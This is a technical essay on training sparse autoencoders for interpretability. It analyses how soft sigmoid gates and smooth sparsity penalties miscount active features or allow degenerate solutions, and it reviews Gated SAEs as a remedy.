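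*Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction outside SAE research, to switch off units of ordinary networks and save computation. During training, the method multiplies each unit's output by a sigmoid gate and adds the sum of the gates to the loss as a stand-in for the number of active units.

### A gate that never closes

Well below the threshold, the sigmoid is almost exactly $e^{(\pi_i-\theta_i)/T}$, so lowering $\pi_i$ by another $T$ divides the gate value by about 2.7 but never makes it zero. If the magnitude is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)$, inactive features leak into the code only when their pre-activations are positive, but every gate adds to $S$.

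No published study appears to have measured how much a sigmoid gate leaks in an SAE, so the sizes below are calculated from the formula and assumed settings. SAE researchers use sigmoids of the pre-activation for other purposes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses one to estimate how adding a small vector to a model's activations would change the probability that each feature fires. Morise trained an SAE that keeps only its 256 largest activations and applied the sigmoid in the analysis after training, so the sigmoid does not leave inactive features partly on.

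The need for a cutoff also makes L0 figures hard to compare. In his *Research Report*, Quaisley tested an activation function that deliberately lets small values through and counted only activations above 0.01, which came to 3.8% of features in the best SAE. For a different design with exact zeros, he counted everything above 0 and got 25.7%. A different cutoff would have changed the first percentage.

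### What leakage does to the count

Suppose an SAE has 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) trains SAEs of this size, with 64 features for each of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, though they keep only the 32 largest activations and have no soft gate. Suppose also that, for some token, 70 features are clearly on and the other 131,002 are all the same distance below their thresholds.

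| Distance below threshold, in temperatures | Gate value | Sum over inactive features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 6,213 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 877 |
| 7.5 | 0.00055 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 5.9 |
| 11.8 | 0.0000075 | 0.98 |

When a feature sits five temperatures below its threshold, its gate passes less than 1% of its magnitude. But with every inactive feature at that distance, the penalty is about 947 when only 70 features are active, and 93% of it comes from features that a hard gate would switch off. For the inactive features to add less than 1 in total, they must sit about 11.8 temperatures below their thresholds. This distance is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of features, so doubling the width of the SAE adds 0.69 to it. For the 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, it would be about 16.6.

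Real inactive pre-activations vary in their distance from the threshold, and this spread increases the total leaked count. The gate value grows exponentially towards the threshold, so the closest features dominate the sum. If the inactive pre-activations follow a normal distribution with a mean 11.8 temperatures below the threshold and a standard deviation of 2 temperatures, the leaked count is about 7, compared with 1 if they were all at the mean.

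The distortion is large because so few of an SAE's features are on. In a network that keeps half its units, a gate value of 0.0067 on the other half raises the average gate only from 0.5 to 0.503. In the SAE above, only 0.053% of features are on, so the same leakage raises the average gate from 0.00053 to 0.0072. One of the penalties Ale and colleagues propose is zero until the average gate exceeds a chosen target, then grows with the square of the excess. If the target were set at 70 features out of 131,072, the average gate would be 13.5 times the target even with exactly 70 features above their thresholds, and training would keep pushing gates down.

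### Constant offsets and moving floors

A large surplus in the penalty can be harmless. If the SAE had an ordinary ReLU code and the unshifted sigmoid penalty $\sigma(5f_i)$ from *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, its inactive features would add $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ each, or 65,501 in total, about 75 times as much as gates five temperatures below threshold. But this surplus is constant, like the 0.01 from the shifted sigmoid, so it has no gradient, and the inactive features stay at exactly zero in the code.

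The surplus of 877 from a soft gate is different, because it moves with the pre-activations. The slope of the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_i} = \frac{g_i(1-g_i)}{T}$$

The gate's slope is about $0.0066/T$ for a feature $5T$ below its threshold. The slope is symmetric about the threshold, so a feature $5T$ above it gets the same push. Training can lower the penalty by moving features that are already off further down, which doesn't change the true count.

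For a rare feature, these useless pushes can outweigh the useful ones. Suppose a feature is on for 0.1% of tokens and sits five temperatures below its threshold on the rest. If it sits five temperatures above the threshold when on, every token pushes its bias down equally hard, so 99.9% of the downward pressure comes from tokens where the feature is off. If it sits ten temperatures above, those tokens supply all but about one part in 146,000. The active tokens contribute most when the feature is exactly at its threshold, where the slope peaks, but the inactive tokens still supply 96% of the pressure.

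When the bias moves, the average true count changes only as tokens cross the threshold, so its slope depends on how many tokens lie right at the threshold. With a sigmoid, tokens far from the threshold also contribute to the slope. Each contributes little, but a rare feature has a thousand or more of them for every token on which it is useful.

This pressure tends to kill features, especially rare ones. A feature improves the reconstruction only on the tokens where it is on, so the pull that keeps it alive is weaker for rarer features, while the push from inactive tokens hardly changes. Per active token, that push is about $6.6\lambda/T$ for a feature that is on for one token in 1,000, and about $66\lambda/T$ for a feature that is on for one in 10,000. The same coefficient can therefore kill a rare feature and spare an equally informative common one.

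The push weakens as a feature's pre-activations fall, so the feature may not die. If its active and inactive pre-activations are 15 temperatures apart, the bias can fall until the inactive ones are ten temperatures below the threshold while the active ones are still five above it. At ten temperatures below, the push is about 150 times weaker than at five below. If the gap is only six temperatures, the same fall in the bias also takes the active pre-activations below the threshold.

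Leakage into the code has the opposite effect. A ReLU that outputs zero blocks the gradient, whereas a partly open gate passes gradient from the reconstruction error, which can revive an inactive feature. Quaisley's best design scales down all but the largest activations and has no sparsity penalty, so it isolates this effect. None of his leaky SAEs had dead features, whereas all those that set the smaller activations to zero had a significant number, with 15.1% in the best one. That SAE yielded 34 good classifiers and the best leaky SAE yielded 45, with 13.2% of the variance unexplained in both. The dead-feature counts may overstate the benefit, because a leaky function makes a feature count as active whenever its pre-activation is positive, even if that activity is useless. Still, the result suggests that leakage into the penalty endangers rare features more than leakage into the code does.

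### What leakage does to the reconstruction

Suppose that every feature leaks an activation of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and that the decoder columns are random unit vectors. Random directions are on average perpendicular, so the squared lengths of the leaks add up:

$$E\,\Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon\,d_i\Big\|^2 = N\varepsilon^2 = 131{,}072 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.13$$

*SAEBench* scales activations to a mean squared norm of 1 for training. On that scale, the leaks add an error of 13% of the average squared norm, even though each is less than a hundredth of a typical active feature's activation. (Seventy perpendicular features of equal strength would each have an activation of about 0.12.)

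The decoder's bias can cancel leaks that are the same on every token, because they add up to a constant vector, but it can't cancel leaks that vary from token to token. If the leaks vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.001, an error of 0.13 remains after the bias removes their average.

A gate value of 0.02 turns a magnitude of 0.05 into a leak of 0.001. If that magnitude is five temperatures below the threshold, the leak is only 0.00033, and the squared error falls to about 0.015. The error depends on the square of the leak, while the penalty depends on the gate value. A setting can therefore look acceptable by its reconstruction error of 1.5% even though its penalty is more than 13 times the true count.

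Random leaks only add noise. Real leaks depend on the input, however, and a trained decoder can use them. A simplified case shows how much they can carry. Let the encoder rows be random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions, with no biases, and let each decoder column equal its encoder row. (*SAEBench* starts training with this tie between encoder and decoder, as do Gao and colleagues, but both let the two drift apart afterwards.) Suppose that no feature reaches its threshold and that every gate is stuck at 0.0067. For any activation $x$, about half the features have a positive pre-activation, and their leaks add up to

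$$\sum_i g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)\,w_i \;\approx\; g\,\frac{N}{2n}\,x = 0.0067 \times 32\,x \approx 0.21\,x$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of dimensions. The leaks alone return 21% of the activation, in the correct direction, and cut the squared error from 1 to about 0.62. A hard count would report that no feature was on.

Training on the reconstruction error encourages the SAE to use this dense side channel. Suppose the features above their thresholds learn to supply the other 79%, so that the SAE reconstructs perfectly. Replacing the soft gate with a hard one then removes the 21% and raises the squared error from 0 to about 0.046. A researcher who examines only the active features would explain only part of the reconstruction, because the rest is spread over some 65,000 features that each contribute almost nothing. This example holds the gate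 at one value, but real gates open further for larger pre-activations, so real leaks can carry more information and need not point along $x$.

Ale and colleagues describe the same gap in their own networks. They warn that with soft gates, accuracy on held-out data can look nearly perfect even when very few units have gates above the cutoff, so they judge sparsity only with hard gates. They partly attribute the gap to their networks' normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size and so often undo the gate's shrinking. An SAE's decoder has no such layer, but the SAE can similarly compensate for a low gate value by raising the feature's magnitude.

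Their remedy is to recompute the normalization layers' averages and variances with the hard gates in place, without changing any learned parameters. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* goes further. After 500 steps with its sigmoid penalty, it ranks the learned scaling factors for the model's internal units, sets the lowest 30% to 0 and the rest to 1, and then trains the smaller model for its task. The equivalent for an SAE would be to switch to hard gates before the end of training, or at least to refit the decoder afterwards. Refitting can correct the sizes of the active features, as it does for L1 shrinkage, but it can't restore information that reached the decoder only through leaks, because the hard gates block those leaks.

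One can easily measure the gap by running a trained SAE on the same tokens with soft gates and then with hard gates. The reconstruction errors from the two runs can be compared, as can the sum of the soft gates and the number of hard gates that are on. A small difference in reconstruction error would show that the decoder does not depend on leakage.

### The temperature trade-off

Lowering the temperature shrinks the leaks but also removes the gradient that the sigmoid was meant to provide. The table shows this for one feature whose pre-activation is 0.1 below its threshold, along with the total that 131,002 such features would add to the penalty.

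| Temperature $T$ | Gate value | Sum over inactive features | Slope of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 35,232 | 1.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 15,616 | 2.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.0067 | 877 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 5.9 | 0.0045 |
| 0.005 | 0.000000002 | 0.0003 | 0.0000004 |

When the gate value $g$ is small, the slope $g(1-g)/T$ is nearly $g/T$. Leakage and gradient are then proportional, so no fixed temperature can remove the leakage and keep the gradient. For the inactive features to add less than 1 in total, their average slope must be below about 1/33,000 of the slope at the threshold.

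The gradient is concentrated in a window around the threshold, somewhat like the bandwidth of a straight-through estimator but with exponential tails instead of sharp edges. The slope exceeds a tenth of its peak within about 3.6 temperatures on either side. Halving $T$ halves this window and doubles the peak, so the gradient acts on fewer features but more strongly. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same tradeoff, in which a steeper sigmoid approximates the step better but is harder to train. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* keeps its steepness fixed at 5 because much larger values may make gradients unstable. Random gates have a version of this problem too. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017), setting the temperature to zero makes the gate exactly binary but removes its derivative.

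Starting training with every feature far below its threshold would avoid the large initial count, but the features would get almost no gradient. Farrell tried something similar with his ratio penalty on GPT-2 small, using a negative initial encoder bias and rescaled encoder weights. This made the code sparse sooner but seemed to make the finished SAE slightly worse.

### Annealing

The usual solution is to anneal the temperature, lowering it during training from a high value, at which many features can still change, until the gates are almost hard. *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019) prunes networks this way. It multiplies each weight by a mask value $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is a trainable number and $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature, and trains the weights and masks together while $\beta$ rises. The mask is deterministic, which avoids the noisy or biased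 gradient estimates of random gates.

Interpretability researchers have borrowed the method to find the parts of a model responsible for some behaviour. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) raises $\beta$ exponentially after each pass through the data, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) replaces the sigmoid with a step function at the end to recover an exact mask. These precedents are encouraging, but circuit probing freezes the model's weights and trains only the masks, so the weights can't learn to depend on half-open masks. An SAE's decoder can learn to depend on half-open gates because it trains alongside them.

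In an SAE, annealing would settle whether each feature is on or off in order of distance from its threshold, farthest first. Suppose $T$ falls exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001. On a token where a feature sits 0.1 below its threshold, the gate's slope drops under a tenth of its peak after 28% of the run, and from then on that token has little influence on whether the feature should be on. Even at the end, inactive features must lie at least 0.012 below their thresholds to add less than 1 in total to the L0 estimate, so a final stretch of training with hard gates would still be useful.

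The penalty also shrinks as the sigmoid gets steeper during training. Even if features 0.1 below their thresholds stayed there, the sum of the gates would fall from over 35,000 to about 70. With a coefficient suited to the end of training, the penalty might therefore overwhelm the reconstruction loss at the start. *SAEBench* raises its sparsity coefficient from zero over the first 5,000 steps, but a soft gate would probably need a slower increase.

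Rescaling the coefficient to keep the total penalty constant, as Karvonen and colleagues did in p-annealing, would work badly here. The coefficient would have to grow about 500-fold over the run to offset the vanishing leaks. Because the sigmoid's slope at the threshold also grows 100-fold, the penalty would end up pushing features at their thresholds about 50,000 times as hard as it did initially.

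Annealing the leak directly avoids this link between the leak and the slope. *TopK Language Models* (2025) does this in language model layers that are trained to pass only their $k$ largest values. Each layer multiplies its other values by a factor that starts at 1, so they initially pass in full, and falls linearly to exactly 0. The paper reports that this gradual change from dense to sparse layers works well in practice. The factor doesn't affect which values count as the largest, and once it reaches 0 the layer is an ordinary top-k layer, with no soft gate left to replace.

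## How can training lower a smooth penalty without becoming sparse?

Leakage makes a soft gate miscount the active features even when training goes as intended. Smooth surrogates also allow degenerate solutions, four of which can be derived with simple algebra on one or two features. In the first three, the penalty falls while the reconstruction stays perfect and the code stays dense. In the fourth, every feature switches off.

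### Small gates and large magnitudes

Take one feature of true strength $a$, with a soft gate $g$ and a separate magnitude $m$, so that its activation is $gm$. The loss is

$$(a - gm)^2 + \lambda g$$

The intended solution for a strong feature is $g = 1$ and $m = a$, which gives a penalty of $\lambda$. Setting $g = 0.01$ and $m = 100a$ gives the same activation with a penalty of $0.01\lambda$. For any gate value $g > 0$, setting $m = a/g$ makes the reconstruction perfect and leaves a loss of $\lambda g$. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gate closes and the magnitude grows, and it approaches zero but never reaches it.

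The smooth penalty then stops removing weak features. At $\lambda = 0.2$, L0 switches off a feature of strength 0.05, because keeping it adds 0.2 to the loss and dropping it adds only 0.0025. Under the smooth penalty, keeping the same feature with a gate of 0.01 and a magnitude of 5 adds only 0.002. Keeping a feature of strength $a$ gives a lower loss than dropping it once its gate is below $a^2/\lambda$, so as the gates shrink toward zero, every feature can stay on while the total penalty also approaches zero.

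A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 blocks this trade. A gate of 1 requires $m = a$ and costs $\lambda$, and a gate of 0 costs $a^2$. The lowest possible loss is the smaller of the two, which is exactly the L0 solution. (Random gates, as in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, are smooth only on average and can output exact zeros, so this calculation does not carry over to them.)

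A simpler change, capping the magnitude $m$ at $M$, brings back the L1 penalty. The penalty for producing an activation $f$ is lowest when $m = M$ and $g = f/M$. It then equals $\lambda f/M$, which is an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda/M$, and it shrinks every active feature by $\lambda/(2M)$.

The same trade undermines a reader's suggestion in an online discussion of Gated SAEs. The gate in that design is a step function, which passes no gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an additional reconstruction term to train it. The reader suggested replacing the step function with a sigmoid and dropping the extra term, so that the loss would be the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the gates.

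A Gated SAE has all the free parameters that the trade needs. Its gate and magnitude share an encoder row $w_i$ to save parameters, but the magnitude scales that row by a learned factor $e^{r_i}$ and has its own bias. With a sigmoid gate, and with $x$ standing for the activation minus the decoder bias, the two parts are

$$g_i = \sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i^{gate}), \qquad m_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e^{r_i}\,w_i\cdot x + b_i^{mag})$$

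Dividing $w_i$ by 100 and adding $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to $r_i$ leaves the magnitude unchanged but makes the gate nearly constant across inputs, so the gate's bias alone sets its value. At a bias of −12, the gate is about 0.000006. Across 131,072 features, these gates sum to 0.8, less than the penalty for a single open gate. Adding another 12 to $r_i$ and multiplying $b_i^{mag}$ by $e^{12} \approx 163{,}000$ restores the activations to their full size. The result is an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with almost no sparsity penalty.

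These factors are enormous, but the parameters need not move far, because the factors are exponentials. Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. With the default settings that Anthropic published for its ReLU SAEs in April 2024, a parameter could move by about 9 over a run. Lowering an already negative gate bias by 9 divides the gate by about 8,000. Nobody in the discussion reported training the sigmoid version, so it is unclear how far the trade would go. Another reader had tried a related smooth gate and saw no clear improvement, but gave no figures.

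Computing the gate and the magnitude from the same pre-activation, as in $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\,\sigma((\pi-\theta)/T)$, closes most of the loophole if the decoder columns have a fixed length. At $T = 0.1$, a feature of strength 1 could still have a gate of 0.01 if $\pi = 100$ and $\theta = 100.46$. But if its strength rose by 1%, $\pi$ would rise to 101, the gate would open almost fully, and the activation would jump from 1 to about 100. Offsetting a small gate with a large pre-activation therefore works only for a feature whose strength hardly varies.

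If the decoder columns can grow, training can again lower the penalty without producing sparse activations. It can shrink $\pi$ until the gate barely responds to it, keep the gate low with a high threshold, and compensate with a longer decoder column.

### Shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder

The rescaling loophole in L1 is open to other penalties too. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* shows that shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder can bring every smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily close to that minimum. The paper adds that deeper decoders generally have the same ambiguity. Penalties that level off for large activations offer no lasting protection, as the cost of one active feature shows:

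| Penalty | $f=1$ | $f=0.1$ | $f=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $\tanh(4f)$ | 0.999 | 0.380 | 0.040 |
| $f/(f+0.2)$ | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| $f^{0.2}$ | 1 | 0.631 | 0.398 |

The flat part of the tanh curve slows the process down. At $f = 1$, shrinking an activation by 1% lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01 but lowers $\tanh(4f)$ by only about 0.00005. The reduction grows once activations reach the steep part of the curve. Activations must shrink by a factor of ten billion to lower the power penalty a hundredfold.

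Fixing every decoder column at unit length removes the freedom to rescale. A second remedy, which *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* includes in its general SAE loss, adds a penalty $\lambda_2\|W_{dec}\|^2$ on the decoder weights. Suppose that a feature contributes an average length $s$ to the reconstruction and has a decoder column of length $n$, so that its average activation is $s/n$. With an L1 coefficient of $\lambda_1$, the two penalties together cost

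$$\frac{\lambda_1 s}{n} + \lambda_2 n^2$$

The combined penalty is lowest at $n^3 = \lambda_1 s/(2\lambda_2)$, where it equals about $1.89\,\lambda_2^{1/3}(\lambda_1 s)^{2/3}$, so rescaling now stops at a finite length. But the sparsity pressure depends on both coefficients. Doubling $\lambda_1$ raises this minimum by 59%, and doubling $\lambda_2$ raises it by 26%. The paper lists this sensitivity to two settings as a disadvantage of ordinary SAEs.

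The third remedy weights each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, giving $\sum_i f_i\|d_i\|$, so the columns can have any length. Anthropic adopted this penalty in April 2024 and believed it was the most important change to its training since *Towards Monosemanticity*, although it had not tested every change separately. With the new setup, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, without any method for reviving them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same penalty in Gated SAEs for *Jumping Ahead* and no longer had to reinitialize dead features during training.

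The decoder-norm weighting also works inside a curved penalty. An Anthropic design from January 2025 applies tanh to the product $f_i\|d_i\|$ instead of to $f_i$.

If an SAE's decoder columns can have any length, its activations need rescaling before they can be compared, because an activation of 1 contributes ten times as much to the output when its column is ten times as long. Anthropic multiplies each feature's encoder row and bias by $\|d_i\|$ and divides its decoder column by $\|d_i\|$. The output stays the same because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. In an SAE with thresholds, each threshold must also be multiplied by $\|d_i\|$.

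Unit-norm decoder columns do not stop training from lowering the penalty by rescaling if the encoder has a free scale. A Gated SAE applies an L1 penalty to the positive gate pre-activations. Dividing a feature's gate row and gate bias by 1,000 does not change the sign of its pre-activation, so the feature is active on the same inputs, and raising $r_i$ by 6.9 restores its magnitude. Its penalty falls a thousandfold while the code and L0 stay the same. The extra reconstruction term prevents this because it trains the gate pre-activations to reconstruct the input.

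### Splitting one feature into many

Even with every scale fixed, some penalties fall when several weak features replace one strong feature. Take a sigmoid centred at 0.5 with a width parameter of 0.1, and subtract its value at zero so that an inactive feature costs nothing:

$$s(f) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{f-0.5}{0.1}\right) - \sigma(-5)$$

One feature with an activation of 1 has a penalty of 0.987. Ten features with activations of 0.1 and the same decoder direction produce the same reconstruction, but their total penalty is only 0.113. L0 rises from 1 to 10, while the penalty falls by almost 90%. The table shows the total penalty when a contribution of 1 is split equally among more and more features.

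| Features | Activation of each | L0 | L1 | $\tanh(4f)$ | Shifted sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.93 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 3.32 | 0.204 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 3.80 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.070 |

The directions don't have to match exactly. If each of the ten columns points 30 degrees away from the target and their components perpendicular to it cancel, each activation must be about 0.115, and the total penalty is still only 0.14.

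The shifted sigmoid rewards splitting because it is convex near zero, meaning that its slope increases there. The first 0.1 of activation costs much less than the later increments, and each new feature gets that cheap first increment again. A penalty that is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and zero at zero cannot have this flaw. For such a penalty and any fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, concavity gives

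$$s(ta) \;\ge\; t\,s(a) + (1-t)\,s(0) \;=\; t\,s(a)$$

Now split an activation $a$ into nonnegative parts $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that add up to $a$. Applying the inequality to each part with $t = a_i/a$ and summing gives

$$\sum_i s(a_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i \frac{a_i}{a}\,s(a) \;=\; s(a)$$

Splitting an activation $a$ across several latents therefore gives a total penalty at least as large as the penalty on $a$ alone. If the latents' decoder columns have unit length but point in different directions, their activations must add up to at least $a$. As long as the penalty never decreases as activations grow, splitting still doesn't lower the total.

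L1 is the borderline case because its slope is constant, so splitting an activation into smaller ones with the same total leaves the penalty unchanged. Tanh, the ratio penalty and powers below one are concave for positive activations, so splitting never lowers them. The same is true of the unshifted sigmoid in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* after subtracting its value at zero. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 5$, the resulting penalty is 0.49 for one activation of 1 and 1.22 in total for ten activations of 0.1.

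The proof requires only a weaker condition, that the penalty per unit of activation, $s(f)/f$, never increases as $f$ grows. *The Convergence Guarantees of a Non-convex Approach for Sparse Recovery* (2012) includes this condition in its definition of a sparseness measure. Minimizing any penalty that meets the definition recovers sparse signals at least as well as minimizing L1 does, in the worst case over all signals of a given sparsity. This guarantee assumes fixed directions and a global minimum, so it does not carry over to an SAE, which learns its directions during training by gradient descent and can get stuck in local minima.

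*A Unified Framework for Constructing Nonconvex Regularizations* (2021) makes it easy to check whether splitting a contribution can lower its penalty. It builds each penalty by integrating a probability density, so the density is the penalty's slope. If the density never increases, the penalty is concave and splitting doesn't lower the total. The exponential distribution meets this condition, but the Rayleigh distribution, which the paper also uses, has a density that starts at zero and rises before it falls. Because the slope is zero at the origin, splitting a contribution into enough small parts can bring its total penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

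*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) uses a related test based on what it calls a Robin Hood operation, which moves part of a large coefficient to a smaller one. This should make a vector count as less sparse, because its coefficients are more even. For example, 0, 1, 3, 5 should rank as sparser than 0, 2, 3, 4, but six of the paper's fifteen measures don't rank them that way. L0 is 3 for both lists, so the test requires a distinction that L0 itself doesn't make.

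The shifted sigmoid from the OthelloGPT experiment, with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10$, ranks the two lists in the wrong order, with totals of 0.67 for the first and 0.49 for the second. After subtracting the sigmoid's value at zero, one activation of 10 adds 0.98 to the penalty, while ten activations of 1 add only 0.15 in total.

Splitting could therefore explain why that SAE was so dense, with about a third of its features activating above 1 on a typical input. Nobody has tested this, and the weak slope near zero may be enough to explain the density. If splitting were responsible, the decoder should contain groups of nearly parallel columns whose features activate together. Retraining with a concave penalty at the same reconstruction error would also test the explanation.

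Concavity doesn't guarantee a low density either. The tanh penalty that Anthropic tried in February 2024 is concave from zero, but it produced many features that were active on a large share of tokens. The proof compares ways of dividing up one contribution on one token, so it doesn't limit how many tokens a feature can be active on.

### Collapse to zero

The fourth failure gives a code that is perfectly sparse and useless. It occurs when the gradient of the penalty reaches the gate but the gradient of the reconstruction error does not. Take a hard gate with pre-activation $\pi$ and a separate magnitude $m$, and penalize the positive part of $\pi$:

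$$(a - H(\pi)\,m)^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)$$

Away from the jump, the step $H$ has zero slope, so the first term contributes nothing to the gradient for $\pi$. The second term has slope $\lambda$ whenever the gate is open, so gradient descent lowers $\pi$. Let $a = m = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\pi = 0.5$. The loss starts at 0.1 and falls almost to zero as $\pi$ approaches zero. Then the gate closes and the loss jumps to 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump, and it is zero once the gate has closed, so gradient descent cannot reopen the gate.

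If this happens to every feature, the SAE outputs only its decoder bias on every token. L0 and the penalty are then both zero, but even the best constant output explains none of the variance. Unlike the other three failures, this one can leave the total loss much higher than it started, because the training gradient omits the increase in reconstruction error from switching features off.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that in a Gated SAE, penalizing the step's output directly would give the gate no gradient from either the reconstruction term or the penalty. They instead penalize the gate's positive pre-activations. The gradient of this penalty only pushes the pre-activations down, so they add an extra reconstruction term to push back. Sharing the encoder row between gate and magnitude would not be enough, because the gate's bias appears only inside the step and would still get no gradient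 from the main reconstruction term.

Any remedy must let both gradients reach the parameter that decides whether a feature is on. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss with respect to a feature's threshold:

$$(R - \lambda)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $R$ is the average increase in reconstruction error from switching the feature off there. Gradient descent lowers the threshold when $R$ is greater than $\lambda$ and raises it when $R$ is smaller. Without $R$, the slope is never positive, so the threshold keeps rising until it is above the feature's pre-activations.

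A milder form of collapse can occur even when both gradients are present. Early in training, the decoder directions are close to random, so keeping a feature on brings little benefit, and the penalty can outweigh it. Anthropic concluded in February 2024 that L1 was killing many features before they found a useful direction. Raising the coefficient gradually gives features more time. Anthropic increased $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of training in its April 2024 setup, and over the entire run in its January 2025 setup.

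### Checks that expose each failure

The simplest check is to record the true L0 alongside the surrogate during training. If the penalty is meant to approximate the count, the ratio of the surrogate to L0 should be near 1. If the ratio falls towards zero, the average active feature is adding less to the penalty, which suggests rescaling if L0 stays the same and splitting if L0 rises.

A fall in a surrogate such as L1 is also a poor guide to how much L0 has changed when nothing is wrong with the run. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and L1 by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. In its SAEs for one layer of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 by 90%, from 264 to 26, but cut L1 by 59%.

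Measuring the sparsity of an SAE with soft gates requires both the number of nonzero entries in the code and the number of gates above one half. When training shrinks the gates and increases the magnitudes to compensate, the first count can be in the tens of thousands while the second is zero. Reporting only the second would make the SAE look extremely sparse.

Comparing soft and hard gates to measure leakage also exposes this trade, because the error rises sharply when the gates are made hard. If all gates are below one half, the hard version outputs only the decoder bias. If a few are above it, their inflated magnitudes reach the decoder in full. The comparison can't detect rescaling or splitting in a ReLU SAE, which already has exact zeros.

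Rescaling and splitting both show up in a histogram of the nonzero activations. The histogram needs a logarithmic activation axis, as in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, because 0.001 and 0.01 fall into the same bar on a linear one. Rescaling shifts the whole distribution to the left, while splitting adds many small values. Plotting $f_i\|d_i\|$ instead of $f_i$ distinguishes them, because multiplying by the column length $\|d_i\|$ cancels the rescaling but leaves the split features small.

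Decoder columns that lengthen while activations shrink are direct evidence of rescaling, which is harmless if the penalty already includes the column lengths. Splitting does not change the lengths, so detecting it requires comparing the columns' directions.

| Failure | Surrogate | Nonzero entries in the code | Most telling check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gates, large magnitudes | Falls towards zero | Many | Error jumps with hard gates |
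| Rescaling | Falls towards zero | Unchanged | Decoder columns lengthen |
| Splitting | Falls | Rise | Many small activations with nearly parallel columns |
| Collapse | Falls to zero | None | All variance unexplained |

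## Can the gate stay exact while only its gradient is smoothed?

A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 blocks inactive features completely and keeps the model from offsetting a small gate value with a large magnitude, but it passes no gradient to the parameters that open and close it. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind published two ways to train such a gate. The Gated SAE trains it through a second reconstruction task that has an ordinary gradient. The JumpReLU SAE puts the exact L0 count in the loss and smooths only the derivative of the step function.

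### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to confine the L1 penalty to the one job that needs it, deciding which features are on. Each feature has one pre-activation for its gate and another for its magnitude:

$$\pi_i^{gate} = w_i\cdot(x-b_{dec}) + b_i^{gate}, \qquad \pi_i^{mag} = e^{r_i}\,w_i\cdot(x-b_{dec}) + b_i^{mag}$$

$$f_i = H(\pi_i^{gate})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i^{mag})$$

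The loss has three terms:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}(f)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i^{gate}) + \|x-\hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi^{gate}))\|^2$$

The last two terms, the L1 penalty and the auxiliary reconstruction term that counteracts it, form an L1 autoencoder inside the larger one, with the positive gate pre-activations as its code. Shrinkage still affects the gate pre-activations, but the main reconstruction uses only their signs.

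In the one-feature example, the gate pre-activation settles at $a - \lambda/2$, so the gate opens only if the true strength $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. The magnitude can still equal $a$. At $\lambda = 0.894$, the gate removes all features weaker than 0.447, while features of strength 1 and 3 keep activations of 1 and 3. An L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ gives exactly the same results, whereas a plain L1 SAE with the same cutoff shrinks the remaining activations.

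The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that its gradient doesn't train the decoder on shrunken activations. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term train the decoder of an SAE on a one-layer language model, the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction got worse. Giving the gate and the magnitude separate encoder rows also made it slightly worse, despite the extra freedom, and so did removing the scale $r_i$. Freezing isn't essential in every version, though. *Jumping Ahead* reports a trade-off similar to the original's with an unfrozen decoder and an L1 penalty weighted by the length of each decoder column.

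*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the auxiliary term in a variant whose features can be positive or negative. Without that term, 98% of the features were dead and the loss recovered fell to 27%, which is close to the collapse that the algebra predicts for such a gate.

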